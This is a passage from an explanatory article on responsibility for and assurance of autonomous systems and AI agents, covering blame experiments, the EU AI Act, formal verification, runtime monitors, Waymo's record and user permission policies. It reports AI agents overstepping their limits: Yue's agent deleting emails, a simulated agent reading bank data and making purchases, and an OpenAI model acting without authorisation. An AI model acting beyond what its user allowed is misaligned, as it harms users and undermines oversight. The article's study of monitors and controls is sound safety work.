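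The description of the AI also affected the ratings. When the same AI was described as a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out, the causality rating for a user who had asked only for money fell from 51 to 25, even though the user's behaviour was unchanged. A company could exploit this by describing its product as a collection of separate components, which would aid the accountability laundering that Crawford worries about.

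The experiments used one fictional crime and online participants from two rich countries, so real jurors might judge differently. They also measured whom people blame, and people may blame the wrong party.

### Keeping authority over the goal

If people are to remain responsible for autonomous systems, they may need to keep certain decisions for themselves. Li, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (October 2026) that these include setting and changing the goal, and signing off decisions for which the rules require an answerable person. AI could do the work, advise on the goal and carry out most of the checks.

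The argument begins with the limits of what a system can check by itself. If two research papers each cite an article with a plausible title, authors and journal, but only one of the articles exists, a program that reads only the papers can't identify the real one. Adding a second program that reads the same papers won't help. Likewise, an agent's records may look the same whether or not it has drifted from its goal, so whoever checks it needs information from outside those records.

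Li and colleagues accept that sensors, databases and other programs, not just people, can supply that information. But they argue that only the people or institutions with the authority to do so may set or revise a system's purposes. They consider only systems that serve human purposes.

Their conclusion therefore follows more from that starting point than from any limit on what machines can do. An AI might be better than its owner at choosing goals that would make her happy, but it would still lack the authority to replace hers, just as a financial adviser who knows best can't spend a client's savings without permission. Anyone who thinks people should give that authority to a wiser machine would have to dispute this on moral grounds.

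Keeping authority over the goal also makes it harder to deny responsibility, although in the bank experiment people were fairly lenient towards a user who had set only a harmless goal. A signature adds to that responsibility because the person who signs accepts a particular result. Li and colleagues insist that signers need enough evidence, enough time and the power to refuse. A manager who has to approve 400 decisions in a morning has meaningful control over very few of them, despite having formal authority over them all. Li and colleagues also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. People sometimes miss an AI's mistakes and sometimes change correct answers.

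### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. The Act's introduction explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, so a system needs little autonomy to qualify. The strictest duties depend on how risky a system's use is rather than on how autonomous it is.

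For high-risk uses such as hiring, Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Oversight must be stronger for more autonomous or riskier systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements resemble the third design property proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, which matches responsibility to ability and authority.

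Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until as late as 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Courts and legislators have shown little sympathy for companies that blame their AI. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline's rules did not allow. As Li and colleagues recount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

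California has since written a similar principle into law. AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that their own conduct did not cause the harm, or that they could not have foreseen it.

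## Assuring the behaviour of an autonomous system

Assurance is evidence and argument that a system will stay within stated limits. A company that must answer for its agent's mistakes will want it to show that it had good reason to trust the agent. Nobody has fixed the agent's steps beforehand, so engineers need grounds for confidence in something else, such as how the agent makes choices or which limits it cannot cross.

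| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying choices | The agent never chooses an option it believes is unsafe | Its beliefs are accurate, and engineers can search its decision rules | It acts on a false belief |
| Runtime assurance | The system stays within a limit, whatever its main controller does | The sensors work, and a safe fallback is always available | The brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed |
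| Limits on use, with statistics | Nothing for certain, but harm is probably rare in familiar conditions | Future conditions resemble past ones | The system meets an unfamiliar scene |
| Permissions | Forbidden actions do not run | Software recognises those actions, and people forbid the right ones | People approve actions they never asked for |

### Verifying what an agent chooses

When regulators certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) argues that when software makes the pilot's decisions, engineers can check whether it will try to keep the aircraft safe, instead of assuming it will.

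Fisher and colleagues' method is for agents with a belief-desire-intention design. The agents' beliefs are entries such as "safe", which other software adds or removes as sensor readings change. Fisher and colleagues prove that the agent never chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad. Proving that nothing bad will ever happen would take a perfect model of the world, so they leave the real-world outcome to separate analysis.

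Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied this to a car's cruise control, which drives at the speed limit but keeps its distance from the car in front. They proved that

□(A accelerate → B safe)

The box means "at every moment", A means that the agent performs an action, and B means that it believes something. In words, whenever the agent accelerates, it believes the car is a safe distance from the one in front.

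The proof uses model checking, in which a program explores every course a system could take and tests the property in each. The cruise control can receive four reports: that the distance is safe, that the car has reached the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating, and that the driver is braking. Each may be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The model checker supplies one combination, runs the agent's code until it acts, and tests the property. It then goes back and tries the other 15. Any of the 16 could follow each action, so the search branches again every time the agent acts. The search ends when every branch has reached a situation the checker has already covered. If the agent ever accelerated without the belief "safe", the checker would return the sequence of events that led to it.

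Many of the errors that this method finds involve two things happening at once. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes an agent with two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is a path. If the programmer gives the second rule priority, the agent behaves correctly in three of the four possible cases, but keeps going when there is an obstacle on the path. Fisher and colleagues found a subtler bug when they failed to prove that a satellite would always return to its orbit. If a request to move arrived during a repair, the satellite could try to go to two places at once.

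The search can become very large, so engineers sometimes assume that certain combinations never occur. Dennis assumed that a driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10 of the 16 combinations. For a related property about braking, this cut the search from 32 minutes to eight. The proof then covers only drivers who behave that way. When Dennis removed the code that stopped drivers from accelerating unsafely, the program still passed under the assumption, although it was no longer correct for drivers who broke it. She therefore added a monitor that compares events on the road with the assumptions, and it raised a warning when a simulated driver broke one.

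Even with such savings, the method suits only small programs. In MIRI's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that an agent's rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but that proof methods do not scale as well. He and his colleagues therefore keep the decision-making agent as small as possible and leave planning and movement to other components.

### How a false belief defeats the guarantee

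The cruise control gets the belief "safe" from another component, which Dennis and colleagues assume calculates it correctly. Suppose the car in front is 30 metres away, but a dirty sensor gives a reading of 80. The component passes the belief "safe" to the agent, and the agent accelerates into the other car. The property that Dennis and colleagues proved still holds, because the agent believed the distance was safe.

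Engineers have to add assumptions about the world to prove something about it. Dennis and colleagues did this for a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in an earthquake. They first proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. A robot whose sensor misses a survivor satisfies this and leaves the survivor behind. They then proved that the robot finds the person, assuming that the sensor detects a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might keep missing each other.

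Fisher and colleagues see an advantage in separating choices from outcomes, because doing so distinguishes an agent that knowingly did something dangerous from one that was mistaken. This distinction would also help an accident investigator. If engineers have proved that the cruise control never accelerates unless it believes accelerating is safe, the investigator can start with the sensors and the distance calculation.

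### What changes with learned models

A language model has no list of decision rules to search and no entry labelled "safe". Its input can be any text, so a checker can't test every case as it could with 16 combinations. Fisher and colleagues left out neural networks because it is often unclear why they act as they do.

One option is to keep learned components out of the top-level decisions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) puts a belief-desire-intention agent in charge of a robot's main decisions so that engineers can verify those decisions. This approach gives up the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

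Another option is to ask a model what it would do in every situation it can reach. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, did this in small test worlds. One is a frozen lake of 16 squares, four of them holes, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Their tool describes a square to the language model and receives a move. It then works out which squares that move could lead to and asks about each of them. Once the tool has covered every square the language model can reach, a model checker calculates the exact probability of an outcome such as falling into a hole.

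This result covers outcomes as well as beliefs only because the researchers wrote the rules of the world themselves. The method also works only if the model keeps no memory of earlier steps and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which the researchers ensured by fixing its random seed. An email agent that remembers what it has read and keeps receiving new text meets none of these conditions.

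Other researchers check a model's actions as it produces them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that translates rules about the order of actions into logic and prevents a model from generating a request that would break them. A shop, for example, might require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening their account. Agents using Agent-C followed the rules in every test. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that it raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its success at tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%. They attribute the improvement in task success to Agent-C producing a permitted action in place of the forbidden one.

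Blocking forbidden actions can fail to make an AI system complete its tasks safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) tested two open-weight models and found that even when a checker stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, the models safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings.

All such checks depend on someone having written the right rule. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues describe, GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, but a proof based on a mistranslated rule can be worse than no proof, because people will trust it. Dantas and colleagues also found that existing verified systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions, and they rated the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low.

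### Handing over to a simpler controller

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a system and overrides its main controller when necessary to keep it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

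The main controller may be a person or a neural network. In a common version called the Simplex architecture, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over when the system gets close to a limit. The difficulty is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule yet from safe states, from which the system can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour is unsafe even though it hasn't hit anything, because it can't stop in time.

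Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The backup controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². The car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, but switching at 40 metres would be too late. The monitor checks the gap only every half second, and between checks the learned controller might accelerate, at up to 2 m/s². In that time the car could travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The backup should therefore take over if

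gap < vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b)

where v is the speed, ε the time between checks, A the greatest acceleration and b the braking rate. Here the threshold is 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres.

| Gap at the check | Who drives next | What happens in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | The learned controller | It accelerates, the backup takes over half a second later, and the car stops 5.65 m short |
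| 54.35 m | The learned controller | It accelerates, the backup takes over half a second later, and the car stops just as it reaches the lorry |
| 50 m | The backup | The car stops 10 m short |

The monitor doesn't need to predict what the learned controller will do, because the rule already allows for the worst it could do in half a second. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change that controller, and the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. The car would still stop in time even if a developer replaced the controller with a far less predictable one.

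The guarantee depends on how hard the car can brake. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs about 55 metres to stop from 21 metres per second. In the second row of the table it has only 44.1 metres, so it would hit the lorry at about 9 metres per second. Engineers could assume the road is always wet, which raises the threshold to about 65 metres, but then the backup would often interrupt unnecessarily on dry days.

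*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off for mobile robots. As circumstances change, the system recalculates the region from which a backup controller can recover, and it chooses between several backups. The car would similarly use the 54-metre threshold only when the road is dry, so its safety would also depend on judging the road correctly.

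The monitor also has to detect the lorry. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) pair a driverless car's learned software with a simpler laser-based detector, which is certain to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance. If the detector is certain to detect the lorry only within 54.35 metres, engineers can't prove that the car in the example is safe above 20 metres per second.

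An earlier design of this kind could respond only by stopping the car, which made it overcautious even when the learned software was working well. In the new design, the safety software first sends the learned software the limit that its planned action would break and requests another action. If that action also fails the check, the backup takes over. The car therefore performs only actions that have passed the check or come from the backup. The proof of safety assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action and that the backup always has a safe one available.

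Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. They used neural networks to keep groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Advance testing is still useful, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using failures found in tests to set the monitor's thresholds, and verified properties to set its rules.

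It can be hard to identify the equivalent of braking for a software agent. Halting Yue's agent early would have saved most of her email. But if an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and not yet booked the new one, halting it leaves the customer without a flight. The designer would have to arrange the work so that the agent is always near a safe stopping point, for example by having it book the new flight first.

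### What Waymo's safety record does and doesn't promise

Engineers can also restrict a system to certain conditions and measure how often it causes harm there. For a driverless car, the conditions might include particular cities, types of road and kinds of weather.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has unusually extensive evidence of this kind. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept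 its cars running on city streets.

The 82% figure is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries overall, but they could perform very poorly in a rare situation and barely change it. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 passes through a construction closure, and that the cars have 100 times as many injury crashes there as human drivers do. This would add a thousandth of the human rate (100/100,000) to their overall rate, so the reduction would be 82.0% instead of 82.1%.

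A record of no injury crashes in closures would not prove much either. On the same assumption, only 2,700 of the 270 million miles would be in closures. When an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Even if those 2,700 miles had passed without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as an unacceptable one injury crash every 900 miles.

The 82% figure also leaves out failures that injure nobody, so the cars entering the closure would not have changed it. Because a fleet's cars generally run much the same software, a scene that confuses one may also confuse others. Several Waymo cars entered the closure, whereas a human driver who misreads a barrier is only one driver making a mistake.

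Keeping the cars off freeways avoids this particular danger, and their record on city streets remains relevant there. But roadworks can appear overnight on any street where the cars may drive. A limit on conditions of use therefore depends on how well the car can detect that conditions have changed, and the car also needs a safe way to respond. Stopping in a live freeway lane, for example, may be more dangerous than carrying on.

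### Letting people set the permissions

Software agents can have limits too, often set by their users. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites Yue's deleted emails as evidence that telling an agent to ask first does not create an enforced limit. It might be better to let users write rules that separate software applies before any action runs.

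In an August 2026 test, Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through one day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading the person's bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that they were travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had already reviewed the actions. It let eight through and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

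| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who set their own rules were the worst protected. The difference was statistically significant against the group that approved every action but not, after correction for multiple comparisons, against the model-review group. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through and felt highly in control.

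Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent asked for permission, and they usually gave it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically. Every attempt to access private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without hindering the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

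Selection may explain part of the high approval rate in this group. People who strongly objected to an action could rule it out with "never", which left the more willing people to answer requests. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes everything that "never" blocked. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk. Yan did not collect their reasons, and the groups differed in several ways at once, so it's unclear which feature of the design was at fault. The experiment also lasted about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages at risk.

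Even a firm "never" needs software that recognises which actions it covers. Yan built a program that uses a language model to classify tools by their descriptions, and tested it on 120 of them. In simulations, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it shouldn't have. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but only by asking people again. (The experiment with participants used classifications that Yan had checked beforehand, so these errors did not affect it.)

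### Agreeing the scope of a task

Four broad categories can't describe a particular job in much detail. Someone may be happy for an agent to spend $900 on a flight but not $12 on insurance. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, sets limits for each task instead. The September 2025 version requires a highly autonomous agent to stay within a scope it shares with its user or another supervisor.

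The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or emails sent), and when the agent must stop and check. The user can set the scope in conversation or from a template, or the product may imply it, as a coding tool does. It should not normally be open-ended, and it should include a timer or something similar so that the agent winds down its work unless someone renews the scope. The agent may not go beyond the scope until the user has approved a change.

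For a flight booking, the scope might let the agent compare airlines and spend up to $1,000, require it to ask before buying anything non-refundable, and expire at six o'clock. The lounge pass and the insurance would be outside the scope even without a rule against them, because neither is part of booking a flight.

The *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but in the tests by Zhang and colleagues an OpenAI model sometimes took actions that its user had not authorised. The software around the model can enforce some limits on what the model may do, such as by refusing payments above $1,000 or ending the session at six. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether phoning the airport is part of booking a flight, so the user still depends on the model's training for such judgements.
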